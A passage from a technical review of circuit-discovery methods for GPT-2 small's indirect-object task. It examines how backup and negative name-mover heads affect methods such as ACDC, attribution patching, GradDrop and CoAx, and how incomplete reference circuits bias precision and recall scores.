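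The interaction score measures a head's interaction with everything else in the model, so a strongly negative value does not show that the head is a backup for the name movers. For heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, most of the interaction must come from components other than the name movers.

Groups of heads can interact just as strongly. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Whether these heads help or hurt as a group therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact, and no score for an individual head in the intact model would reveal this.

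Some common benchmarks cannot show whether a discovery method misses backup heads. Researchers often test methods on small transformers built from programs by a compiler called Tracr, because the correct circuit is then known exactly. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly just add up. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found essentially no interaction between components in 99 of them. A method could therefore do very well on such a benchmark and still overlook the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

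### Negative heads and the choice of measure

Negative heads have large effects even when the rest of the model is working normally. In the same experiments, corrupting head 10.7 in the clean run raised the logit difference by 1.25, and corrupting 11.10 raised it by 0.83. Both effects are much larger than the effect of corrupting name mover 9.9. Whether a method keeps these heads depends on how it defines loss.

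When ACDC maximizes the logit difference, it keeps a connection only if removing it lowers that difference by at least the threshold. Removing a negative head's output connection raises the difference, so ACDC discards that connection. Conmy and colleagues found that, with this measure, ACDC did not recover the negative heads at any threshold. Maximizing the logit difference can also produce circuits with a much larger difference than the whole model has. Some small circuits had a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the model.

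The KL divergence penalizes any departure from the model's output, including too much confidence in the right answer. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible words and the model's logit difference is 3:

| Change | New logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 95.3% | 0 |
| Remove a negative head | 4 | 98.2% | 0.017 |
| Remove a helpful head | 2 | 88.1% | 0.031 |

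Removing the negative head is now penalized, but only about half as much as removing a helpful head with an equally large effect on the logit difference. A threshold between the two penalties would keep the helpful head and discard the negative one.

This may partly explain why ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.0575, it returned the nine-head circuit mentioned earlier, which includes neither 10.7 nor 11.10. At 0.00398, it kept 443 of the model's 32,923 connections, including some between the negative heads, but it also included extraneous heads such as 9.2 and 11.11.

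The paper's appendix leaves it unclear whether the nine-head circuit includes any backups. One part classifies the nine heads as previous token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, but another part states that the circuit has no previous token heads. There are only seven S-inhibition heads and primary name movers in total, so if the second statement is right, at least two of the nine belong to some other class, possibly the backups.

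The choice of measure also changed how well each method recovered the published circuit's connections as a whole. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

| Method | Matching the output probabilities (KL divergence) | Maximizing the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Gradient scores | 0.789 | 0.836 |

ACDC and subnetwork probing did better with the KL divergence, but the gradient method did better with the logit difference. One likely reason is that the gradient method takes the absolute value of each score, so a head that strongly lowers the logit difference ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. Another possible reason is that the KL divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient-based estimate has little to measure. The comparison covers all 1,041 connections in the reference circuit,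 so it does not show how much of the difference in performance comes from negative heads.

Conmy and colleagues considered two ways of preserving the logit difference without rewarding a circuit for exceeding the model's value. The first was to match the model's logit difference instead of maximizing the circuit's. This was unstable, and in one run of an early version the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, on both sides of the model's value. Whenever the circuit is above that value, removing a helpful component brings it closer, so the algorithm discards components it would otherwise keep. The second was to keep any connection whose removal changes the logit difference by more than the threshold in either direction. In principle this protects negative heads, but on this task it recovered the published circuit even less well than maximizing the logit difference did.

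Methods that rank components can also use either signed effects or absolute values. In a ranking from most helpful to most harmful, negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 are near the bottom, so a researcher who keeps the top 26 heads will omit them. By absolute value, both rank above 9.9, as does backup head 11.2, which has an effect of −0.36 in the intact model. Absolute values do not show whether a head helps or harms, so the sign is worth recording as well.

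A method can also miss a head if it averages the head's effects before taking the absolute value. If a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient estimate on each pair of sentences before averaging, which would give this head a score of 1.

The size and even the sign of a negative head's effect depend on which other heads are present. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the effects of 10.7 and 11.10, and removing the primary name movers makes the effect of 10.7 positive, at 0.27. A researcher who measured 10.7 only after removing the primary name movers would class it as mildly helpful.

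### Correcting the gradients

Attribution patching can also misestimate a component's effect. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways it misses components that ablation would show to be important. They studied Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and corrected both problems in a method they call AtP*.

The first problem is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query or key barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the query with one from another sentence may still move the attention to other tokens. The correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

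The second problem is that a head's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, which magnifies small errors in the estimate. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 through later layers, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop, the proposed remedy, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, then sums the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers.

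In a 12-layer model where the whole response comes from one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. The exact match with the true value is a coincidence, but the head is now less likely to be overlooked.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in the 12-billion-parameter model, using a prompt about which country a city is in. Among the largest misses it corrected, one neuron had a direct effect 5.35 times its total effect and another 12.2 times, compared with 0.77 times for a typical neuron with any direct effect. These high ratios suggest strong cancellation. A third neuron among these misses had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain every miss. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about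 half that if some results are reused. It also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to occur only on particular ones. For attention heads on a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the attention correction without GradDrop. They did not compare their results with the published GPT-2 circuit.

In the toy model, GradDrop would help detect the primary path but not the backup. The primary path has a direct effect of 1, which the backup's response reduces to 0.1. Blocking the gradient through the backup restores the value to 1. The backup's own gradient is zero because q = 1, and it stays zero because blocking gradients elsewhere does not change q.

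*AtP* also includes a check for missed components, which may be more useful for finding backups. The check removes random subsets of components and compares the average damage when a given component is in the subset with the average damage when it is not. If each component is removed with probability p, the toy backup's score is 0.9p, because the primary path is missing in a fraction p of the trials. Kramár and colleagues treat this score as a bias because they want to estimate effects in the otherwise intact model, but it could help find backups. The score would be very small for a head that responded only when all three name movers were gone, because with p = 0.1 that happens in one trial in a thousand.

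*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so when the score for one token falls, the other tokens receive more attention. If they carry similar information, the head's output barely changes, and the gradient for an influential attention score can vanish. The paper's method, GIM, adjusts the gradient through the softmax, holds the LayerNorm divisor fixed and normalizes the gradients. The paper reports state-of-the-art results in locating circuits across several models. It also finds that each change contributes, but leaves open why.

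GIM corrects for one token compensating for another within a head, but the backup name movers are separate heads. More generally, a more accurate gradient brings the estimate closer to what an actual ablation would give. Ablating the toy backup has exactly zero effect while the primary path is intact, so a researcher has to weaken or remove that path before measuring the backup.

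## Finding backup heads by removing the main heads first

Ablating a backup head should have a larger effect once the primary name movers are removed. In a July 2026 preprint, Gong and colleagues used this idea to rank heads with a method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher specifies the primary heads, here 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. CoAx then measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the primary heads in place and then with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. In the toy model of a backup, the backup's effect would grow from 0 to 0.9, while an irrelevant component's would stay at 0.

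Gong and colleagues used a model of the same form to prove that measuring the intact model is sometimes not enough to identify backup heads. A perfectly idle backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, and in that case no score computed from those three quantities can distinguish them.

### The score and its cost

The CoAx score of a head is

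E(change from ablating the head after the primary heads) − E(change from ablating the head in the intact model),

where E measures the size of a change in the model's output. Ablating a head shifts the logit of every token in the vocabulary. E first subtracts the average shift, because moving all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. It then squares what remains and weights each token by its probability p in the intact model:

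E = sum over all tokens of p × (change in logit − average change)².

The average change uses the same weights, and the researchers average E over sentences. When the change to the intact model is small, E is about twice the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the change.

Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 95.3% and "John" has the remaining 4.7%. If ablating a head in the intact model lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1, E is about 0.0004. If ablating the same head after removing the primary heads lowers the logit by 1, E is 0.045, so the head's score is close to 0.045.

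E does not depend on which name is right, so a researcher can use it on a task with no single correct answer. But it treats helpful and harmful effects alike. Because E squares the logit changes, it also favours heads that already have a large effect. A head whose effect on the logit grows from 1.0 to 1.1 outranks one whose effect grows from 0 to 0.4, although the second looks much more like a backup.

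Excluding the three primary heads leaves 141 candidates. Scoring them takes 283 forward passes, two for each candidate and one for the model without the primary heads, not counting the run of the intact model. Scoring needs no gradients. With 48 sentences on one GPU, it took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Removing the primary heads together also captures responses that occur only when two or three of them are missing. Pairing each candidate with one primary head at a time and adding up the results takes more compute, at 567 forward passes. It recovered the listed backups almost as well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.927 against 0.941, so on this task the interactions between pairs of heads provide most of the information needed to identify backups.

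### Recovering the eight listed backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on 96 sentences from one template and repeated the test with four random samples of sentences. They counted the eight published backup heads as correct and the other 133 candidates as incorrect.

| Method | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Intact | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
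| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | Primary heads removed | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching | Primary heads removed | 0.767 |
| GradDrop | Primary heads removed | 0.779 |
| Attribution patching | Difference between the two states | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | Difference between the two states | 0.938 |
| Single ablation (CoAx) | Difference between the two states | 0.941 |

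Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Measuring heads only after the removal doesn't separate the backups from heads that were already important, and subtracting each head's effect in the intact state corrects for this. The same subtraction raised the score of GradDrop, a gradient method, from 0.665 to 0.938. The choice of output measure matters less, since CoAx still scored 0.905 when E was replaced with a plain sum of squared logit changes.

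The eight backups rank slightly above a typical unlisted head in the single-ablation ranking (ROC-AUC 0.603), although the preprint describes them as near the bottom. None of them made the top 20, so a researcher using that ranking would probably never have looked at them.

The CoAx score varied by only about 0.004 between samples of sentences. Having only eight correct heads creates more uncertainty. Resampling the heads gave a 95% interval of 0.885 to 0.986 for CoAx and 0.471 to 0.828 for GradDrop in the intact model, so the advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Among the candidates in layers 9 to 11 alone, CoAx scored 0.909 and single ablation 0.691, so the advantage does not come from a preference for late layers, where all eight backups are.

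The figures in the table come from zero ablation, whereas Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. When Gong and colleagues used averages instead of zeros, CoAx rose to 0.974 and single ablation in the intact model rose to 0.753. The best intact-state method in the table scored only 0.665, so some of the apparent weakness of intact-state scores comes from zero ablation. Gong and colleagues took their averages from ordinary task sentences and pooled all positions in the sentence, so these averages still differ from the ones Wang and colleagues used in 2022.

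Mean ablation also removes different amounts of signal from different sentences. Ahmad and colleagues measured it on their dose scale, where 1 is a name mover's normal output and −1 is its output when the names are swapped. The median dose was close to 0 for heads 9.6 and 9.9, as intended. But the dose for 9.6 fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9.

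### Removing the wrong heads

The backups respond to the loss of the primary name movers in particular. Gong and colleagues tested this because any damage to the model might make late heads more important, and the ranking would then be weak evidence about the name movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primary name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the logit difference and changed the output (measured by E). Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40 on new sentences, compared with about 0.94 for removing the name movers.

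Removing other parts of the published circuit did not work well either. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688 and removing the induction heads gave 0.359, although each removal lowered the logit difference by about 1.3, far more than removing the name movers did.

A researcher does not need to remove all three name movers to find the backup heads. Removing one gave an ROC-AUC of 0.94, and removing two gave 0.97. Also removing irrelevant heads is more harmful. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.92 with one extra head and to 0.74 with four.

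LayerNorm is the other possible confounder, because it rescales whatever is left in the residual stream after an ablation. Gong and colleagues recorded the divisors from the intact model and reused them in the ablated runs. With this change, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other candidates dropped from around zero to below zero. Rescaling therefore accounts for some of the backups' measured growth, but it also inflates the growth of the other heads, which makes the backups harder to pick out.

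### How the remaining heads make up the loss

Zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%, compared with 5% in the 2022 experiment. The type of ablation may explain some of the gap, but the sentences also differed. Gong and colleagues then added up each group's direct contribution to the logit difference:

| Group | Intact model | Primary name movers removed | Change |
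|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight listed backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The listed backups nearly tripled their contribution, but they replaced only 44% of what the name movers had supplied. The other heads, which include the two negative name movers, replaced slightly more, 46%. Much of that 46% probably came from the negative name movers suppressing "Mary" less, since McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to those two heads.

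CoAx is likely to miss that half of the recovery because it ranks heads by how much their effect grows after ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting head 10.7 had a much smaller effect after they ablated the name movers, so CoAx should rank it near the bottom.

Head 10.6 is an example of what CoAx is used to find. In the intact model, the head puts 29% of its attention on "Mary" at the token "to", but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the main heads are removed, it adds 0.21.

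When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average loss from ablating a single backup rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This gradual rise fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues that such heads oppose the name movers continuously, rather than switching on when the name movers fail.

Removing both groups together shows how much they substitute for each other. Removing only the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. With all eleven removed, the model in Gong and colleagues' experiments still had a logit difference of about 1.27, so other parts of the model were still producing a clear preference for "Mary". *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well researchers can predict the effects of interventions,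 also reproduced the backup behaviour by ablating the same groups.

### Are the unlisted heads errors?

Four of the top eight heads in the CoAx ranking are on the published list of backups. Guessing would find about 0.5 of the listed backups on average, so four is a good result, but under the usual scoring the other four are false positives. Some of those four may be real backups, because Wang and colleagues used an arbitrary cut-off to make the list.

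Gong and colleagues ran three causal tests on the top eight heads from several methods. In the first, they added the eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups and measured its incompleteness. They used a narrow form of the 2022 completeness test, removing only the primary name movers and comparing how far the logit difference fell in the circuit and in the model. In the second, they removed the name movers and froze the eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that the heads could not respond to the removal. The further fall in the logit difference measures how much that response had helped. In the third, they removed the eight heads along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one they got by removing the listed backups.

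| Source of the eight heads | Listed backups among them | Incompleteness after adding them | Loss from freezing them | Distance from listed-backup removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 8 | 0.300 ± 0.027 | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Single ablation, name movers removed | 1 | 0.181 ± 0.027 | 0.03 ± 0.08 | 1.71 |
| GradDrop, intact model | 0 | 0.309 ± 0.031 | 1.36 ± 0.03 | 2.70 |
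| Co-activation | 3 | 0.403 ± 0.038 | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 1.79 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.499 ± 0.073 | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 1.24 |

The ± values are standard deviations across the four samples of sentences. Without any added heads, the incompleteness was 0.474.

It is safer to conclude that the CoAx heads complete the circuit about as well as the published backups, rather than better. Their result is better by 0.064, but the ranges of one standard deviation around the two figures just touch. The preprint's paired comparisons show that the CoAx heads clearly improve on the circuit without backups and on random heads, but these comparisons do not include the published list.

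The control with single ablation after the removal weakens this evidence further. Adding its eight heads gave the lowest incompleteness of all, 0.181, although only one is a listed backup and freezing them made almost no difference. The incompleteness score here compares only the circuit's and the model's losses from removing the name movers. Adding generally important heads can bring these losses closer together without restoring the heads that compensate.

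The freezing test is better evidence. Freezing the CoAx heads caused a loss of 0.90, and freezing the listed backups caused a loss of 0.57, a difference well beyond the variation between samples. The CoAx set contains only four of the eight listed backups, and freezing those four would probably cause no more loss than freezing all eight. If so, the four unlisted heads in the set account for at least 0.33 of the 0.90 loss. This is an estimate, because the heads affect each other and the experiment did not freeze the unlisted ones on their own.

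The published list was also at a disadvantage because two of its eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, come too early in the model to respond to the name movers. Freezing those two has no effect, so the loss of 0.57 comes from the other six.

Freezing a head could cause a large loss even if the head doesn't copy names. Freezing head 10.7, for example, would force it to keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength, which would lower the logit difference a lot. This may be why freezing the GradDrop heads, which include no listed backups, caused a loss of 1.36. It may also explain why the losses for random sets varied so much, since some could have included a negative head by chance.

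Another measurement suggests that some of the unlisted CoAx heads are not dormant backups. In the intact model, ablating one of the top eight CoAx heads lowered the logit difference by 0.112 on average, compared with 0.046 for a listed backup. After the name movers were removed, these figures rose to 0.136 and 0.102. So on average the CoAx heads already mattered in the intact model, and their effect grew less than half as much as that of the listed backups. One would expect this from a score that squares effects and so favours heads that are already important.

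Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them avoids that bias. The ratio reached a ROC-AUC of 0.984, with an average of 5.75 of the eight listed backups in the top eight and all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the difference as their main score because its theory is simpler and it avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. The eight heads chosen by the ratio gave an incompleteness of 0.258 and a freezing loss of 0.69. Each was either within the range of the CoAx results or between those results and the published list's.

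The third test cannot show whether the unlisted heads are errors, because it treats the result of removing the listed backups as correct. A method that found better backups than the published ones would score worse for it. The preprint says that CoAx closely matches the listed backups on this test, but a distance of 0.99 is large when removing the name movers and listed backups together causes a drop of only 1.30. Random heads were not much further away, at 1.24. CoAx did much better than random heads at matching the full output probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

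Together, the tests make it unlikely that all four unlisted heads are mistakes. But because they treat the eight heads as a group, they do not establish that any particular unlisted head is a backup.

### Labels that depend on how researchers made them

Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by measuring direct effects after removing the name movers, so a method that does something similar has an advantage when scored against their list. To measure this advantage, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference rose after the removal. This ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.971, higher than CoAx's.

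Its top eight heads matched the listed backups less well in the causal tests. Freezing them caused a loss of 1.62, almost three times the loss from freezing the listed backups, and removing them gave a distance of 1.33, compared with 0.99 for CoAx. Head 10.7 was repeatedly among the eight, because its direct contribution rises when it stops suppressing "Mary". Wang and colleagues had put 10.7 in another class, so it counts as an error here, although it helps the model recover. It should count as an error only if the researcher is looking for heads that copy names, rather than for everything that compensates.

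Gong and colleagues searched the intact model and found five heads, including the unlisted 11.1 and 11.6. These heads provide a second set of labels that does not depend on removing anything. In the same search, the three heads with the largest direct contributions were exactly the primary name movers.

After the researchers removed the name movers, the five heads' direct contribution rose by 0.187, compared with 0.047 for similar heads in the same layers. Freezing the five caused a drop of 0.514, compared with 0.134 for the similar heads. CoAx scored 0.983 against these labels. Its score stayed between 0.970 and 0.992 when they varied the selection rules in 20 ways, so its success does not depend on labels made by removing the name movers.

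Single ablation scored only 0.444 against the new labels, partly because the researchers chose heads that contribute little in the intact model. Single ablation ranks heads by their effect in that model, so it was bound to rank these heads low.

The second set of labels also shows that a researcher can find likely backups in the intact model. Attention to "Mary" at the final position gives a ROC-AUC of 0.96 for the eight published backups, slightly higher than CoAx. These backups give "Mary" 19% of their attention on average, while other heads give it 3%. The proof that measurements on the intact model can fail concerns a backup that looks exactly like an irrelevant head, but the real backups look like name movers. However, a researcher must know what the primary heads attend to before using this clue, while CoAx doesn't require that knowledge.

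### Heads that are active together

Backups and primary heads might also be active on the same sentences. Gong and colleagues measured this co-activation, without ablating anything, as the correlation between the size of a candidate head's output and the size of the name movers' outputs. This measure recovered the listed backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93, almost as well as CoAx.

Much of that score seems to come from depth, because late heads tend to be active together. Among the heads in layers 9 to 11, co-activation's score fell to 0.776, while CoAx's stayed at 0.909. Adding the eight most co-active heads to the circuit left its incompleteness at 0.403, a worse result than any other method in the table except random choice.

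Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, reached a similar view of co-activation by studying other models. Xu grouped heads that focused their attention strongly on the same inputs, then compared the effect of zeroing each group with that of zeroing random groups of the same size. In two models with about a billion parameters, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, zeroing the groups did more damage than zeroing random ones. Zeroing ten heads in OLMo 1B, for example, cut its accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while zeroing random heads slightly reduced its loss.

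In OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks, Xu had to sort the inputs by routing pattern before clear groups of co-activating heads appeared. Zeroing the 22 heads of the best group improved the model's predictions. The co-activation was a real statistical pattern, but the heads were not helping the model. Xu therefore treats such groups as candidates to test by ablation.

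For backup heads, that test has to be run after removing the primary heads. In the intact model, removing all eight listed backups lowers performance by only 0.30, so a real group of backups could look unimportant.

### What the method needs, and how far it extends

CoAx works only if the researcher already knows the primary heads. Wang and colleagues had found them by hand in GPT-2 small. In an unfamiliar model, a researcher would probably use an intact-state method first, but such methods can underrate a primary head when its backups compensate well. Gong and colleagues leave the search for primary heads as a separate problem. Their results with one or two name movers suggest that starting from an incomplete set of primary heads is safer than adding guesses.

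GPT-2 small's indirect-object task is the only case with published backup labels, so tests elsewhere need another standard. For 12 combinations of sentence form and removed heads in GPT-2 small, the researchers froze candidates one at a time to measure how much each had contributed after the removal. The rank correlation between this contribution and the CoAx score was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations, but it averaged only 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.20. Even when the removed heads were the name movers, it was only 0.20. CoAx is therefore much better at finding listed backups than at predicting how much each head compensates. Many candidates probably do not compensate at all, and ranking them essentially at random would lower the correlation.

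The researchers also tried CoAx on the induction heads of eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four main induction heads, then also removed the ten highest-ranked remaining heads, and measured the damage to the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. In all eight models, the damage was greater than when they removed ten random heads instead. On average, it was 6.7 times as great. However, GradDrop averaged 6.9 times without a second measurement, and one Qwen model accounted for much of both averages. Heads that are simply important also score well on this test, whether or not they compensate for anything.

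CoAx can miss backup heads that are redundant with each other. It removes the primary heads and then one candidate at a time, so if either of two backups can fully replace the primary heads, ablating just one changes little and both get low scores. Gong and colleagues note that the method could be run again with the first backups found added to the removed set. A second round would take about half as many forward passes because it can reuse the measurements on the intact model. The logit difference of 1.27 that remains after removing all eleven listed name movers suggests that there are more heads to find.

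## Precision and recall against an incomplete reference

Later researchers used Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads as an answer key and counted any unlisted head that a method found as an error. Under this scoring, four of CoAx's top eight heads are errors, although some of them probably help the model recover.

### From a circuit diagram to an answer key

ACDC returns connections between components, so Conmy and colleagues needed a list of correct connections as well as correct heads. In the 2022 paper's diagram, arrows join whole classes of heads. They replaced each arrow with connections from every head in one class to every head in the other, so the arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three primary name movers became 12 connections. They also added the connections between the circuit's heads and the MLPs, the model's input and its output. The resulting reference contains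 1,041 of the model's 32,923 connections, about 3%. A connection counts as correct if it fits this rule, whether or not it matters for the prediction.

To score a method against the reference, they did the following:

1. They ran the method at many settings, such as different thresholds for ACDC.
2. For each resulting circuit, they calculated recall, also called the true-positive rate, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of the 31,882 unlisted connections it contains.
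3. They kept the circuits that no other circuit beat on both rates, plotted them and measured the area under the curve.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" connects plotted circuits with steps instead of sloping lines. If one circuit has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the next has 80% and 15%, the curve stays at 60% until the false-positive rate reaches 15%. The paper calls this choice pessimistic because it gives a method no credit for circuits the method might have found in between.

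A low false-positive rate can be misleading when the reference is such a small part of the model. A method that recovers 80% of the listed connections with a false-positive rate of 5% finds 833 listed connections and 1,594 unlisted ones, so its precision is only 34%.

Scoring components instead of connections can also change the result. When ACDC maximized the logit difference, its ROC-AUC rose from 0.589 for connections to 0.777 for components. When the gradient method used the KL divergence, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.668 with the same change. Conmy and colleagues consider component scoring fairer to the methods that select whole components, but less suitable for ACDC.

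They also warned that the reference was not fully reliable, because the researchers who traced these circuits by hand had probably included unnecessary connections and missed more important ones. On their sentences, the reference circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the whole model, so a method that reproduced it exactly would still lose about a fifth of the model's preference for the right name.

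Both kinds of error appeared in another task Conmy and colleagues studied, in which a four-layer model predicts variable names in Python documentation. Other researchers had already traced a circuit for this task by hand. Two of its heads, 0.2 and 0.4, proved irrelevant on these prompts, so Conmy and colleagues left them out of the reference. ACDC also found head 1.0, which was not in the original circuit. The researchers who had traced that circuit later added 1.0 because it improved performance. Scored against their original circuit, head 1.0 would have counted as a false positive even though ACDC was right to include it.

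The reference circuit for that task also performed badly. Its average logit difference was −1.6, so it favoured the wrong variable names, while the whole model's was 0.48. One ACDC run produced a circuit with a logit difference of 0.32, which described the model better than the reference did, even though it matched the reference imperfectly.

For a third task, completing a range of years, the original circuit included so many early connections into the middle layers that they would have made up more than half of the reference. As a compromise, Conmy and colleagues added only the connections from early MLPs. This was a reasonable way to keep one part of the circuit from dominating the score, but a different compromise would have changed every method's score.

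### How later papers use the list

*IBCircuit* adapts the protocol to attention heads. It adds noise to every head's output at once and learns how much noise each head can take without changing the model's predictions. The heads that tolerate the least noise rank highest. The researchers keep the top 10% of heads, then 20% and so on up to 100%, and draw the ROC curve with the same pessimistic steps. Because successive cuts are about 14 heads apart, a random ranking would score about 0.45 instead of 0.5. *IBCircuit* describes the correct heads only as the canonical circuit from previous work and doesn't specify which heads that includes.

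The paper also defines an ideal circuit as one that contains no redundant components. The backup name movers are largely redundant while the name movers are working, so a method that found an ideal circuit would leave them out and lose recall against the published list of 26 heads.

In the CircuitKIT library paper, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used a shorter reference list of 15 heads. They ran six discovery methods on GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with this list. Precision and recall are equal because both sets have 15 members. Edge attribution patching, a gradient method, found nine of the 15 heads (60%), and one of its variants found ten. IBCircuit found five and ACDC found two.

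The key lists six classes of heads, including the backup name movers but not the negative name movers. Those six classes contain 24 heads in the published circuit, nine of which are missing from the key. ACDC's result shows that some of the nine are backups. Its top 15 heads included every head in layer 10, six of which are in the published circuit: the primary name mover 10.0, the negative name mover 10.7 and four backups. Only two of ACDC's 15 heads matched the key, so the key must leave out at least four of these six, including at least two backups. Against all 26 heads in the published circuit, at least six of the 15 would have been correct, raising ACDC's precision from 13% to at least 40%.

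The candidates also included the 12 MLP layers, which can never be correct because the key contains only heads. Edge attribution patching and its variants each selected the first layer's MLP as one of their 15 components. This counts as a mistake even though removing that MLP makes the model favour the wrong name. A method called contextual decomposition selected 12 MLPs and none of the 15 heads in the key.

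In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues also allowed individual MLP neurons as candidates. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these in each layer, which brings the total to about 37,000 candidates. They asked each method for 50, 100, 150 or 200 components and measured only recall, which does not penalize components missing from the reference list. Precision would be hard to interpret here, because a method that returned 200 components would score at most 13% even if it found all 26 heads.

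They are wrong to write that the number of candidates makes full recovery impossible. It makes full recovery difficult, but 50 places are more than enough for 26 heads. They also call the published circuit a ground truth, a stronger description than Conmy and colleagues were willing to defend.

They also used the recovery percentage to compare settings of their own method. Recovery rose with the number of training steps devoted to classifying components, and it was highest when matching the model's output had a weight of three-quarters in one training objective. If researchers choose settings this way, the list is no longer an independent test of the method. Here, a measure that does not depend on the list favoured the same weighting, so the choice probably does not rest on the list alone.

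| Source | What the score covers | Do backup heads count as correct? | Do negative heads count as correct? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | Mainly connections, also components | Yes, judging by the total of 26 heads | Yes | ROC-AUC |
| *IBCircuit* | Heads | Not specified | Not specified | ROC curve |
| Seth and colleagues | Heads, with MLP layers as candidates | Only some | The class is not named | Recall and overlap in the top 15 |
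| Zheng and colleagues | Heads, with MLP neurons as candidates | Not specified | Described as part of the circuit, but the scored list is not specified | Recall at four circuit sizes |

### The same findings under different lists

Suppose method A returns 14 of the 16 core heads. Method B returns the same 14 plus six more heads from the published circuit: both negative heads and four of the eight backup heads.

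| Findings | Reference list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (14 heads) | 16 core heads | 14/14 = 100% | 14/16 = 88% |
| B (20 heads) | 16 core heads | 14/20 = 70% | 14/16 = 88% |
| A (14 heads) | 26 published heads | 14/14 = 100% | 14/26 = 54% |
| B (20 heads) | 26 published heads | 20/20 = 100% | 20/26 = 77% |

A is better when scored against the core list, because it has the same recall as B and no false positives, but B is better when scored against the full list. Each method's output is the same in both comparisons, so a researcher who reports only "precision on the IOI circuit" hasn't said which list was used, and the ranking depends on that.

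Now suppose that B also returns three heads that compensate for missing name movers but are not on the published list. Only 20 of its 23 heads are listed, so its precision falls from 100% to 87%, even though all 23 findings are correct and together describe more of the model than before.

### Measured and true precision

The general result follows from counting the findings. Suppose a method returns n heads, of which t are on the list, u are real but unlisted and e are errors, and suppose for now that every listed head is real. Then

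measured precision = t/n

true precision = (t + u)/n

true precision − measured precision = u/n.

Measured precision is therefore too low by the share of findings that are real but missing from the reference. In the example, this share (u/n) is 3/23, or 13%, which is the amount of precision B lost.

Four of CoAx's top eight heads are on the reference list (t = 4, n = 8), so measured precision is 50%. True precision could be from 50% to 100%, depending on how many of the four unlisted heads are real backups.

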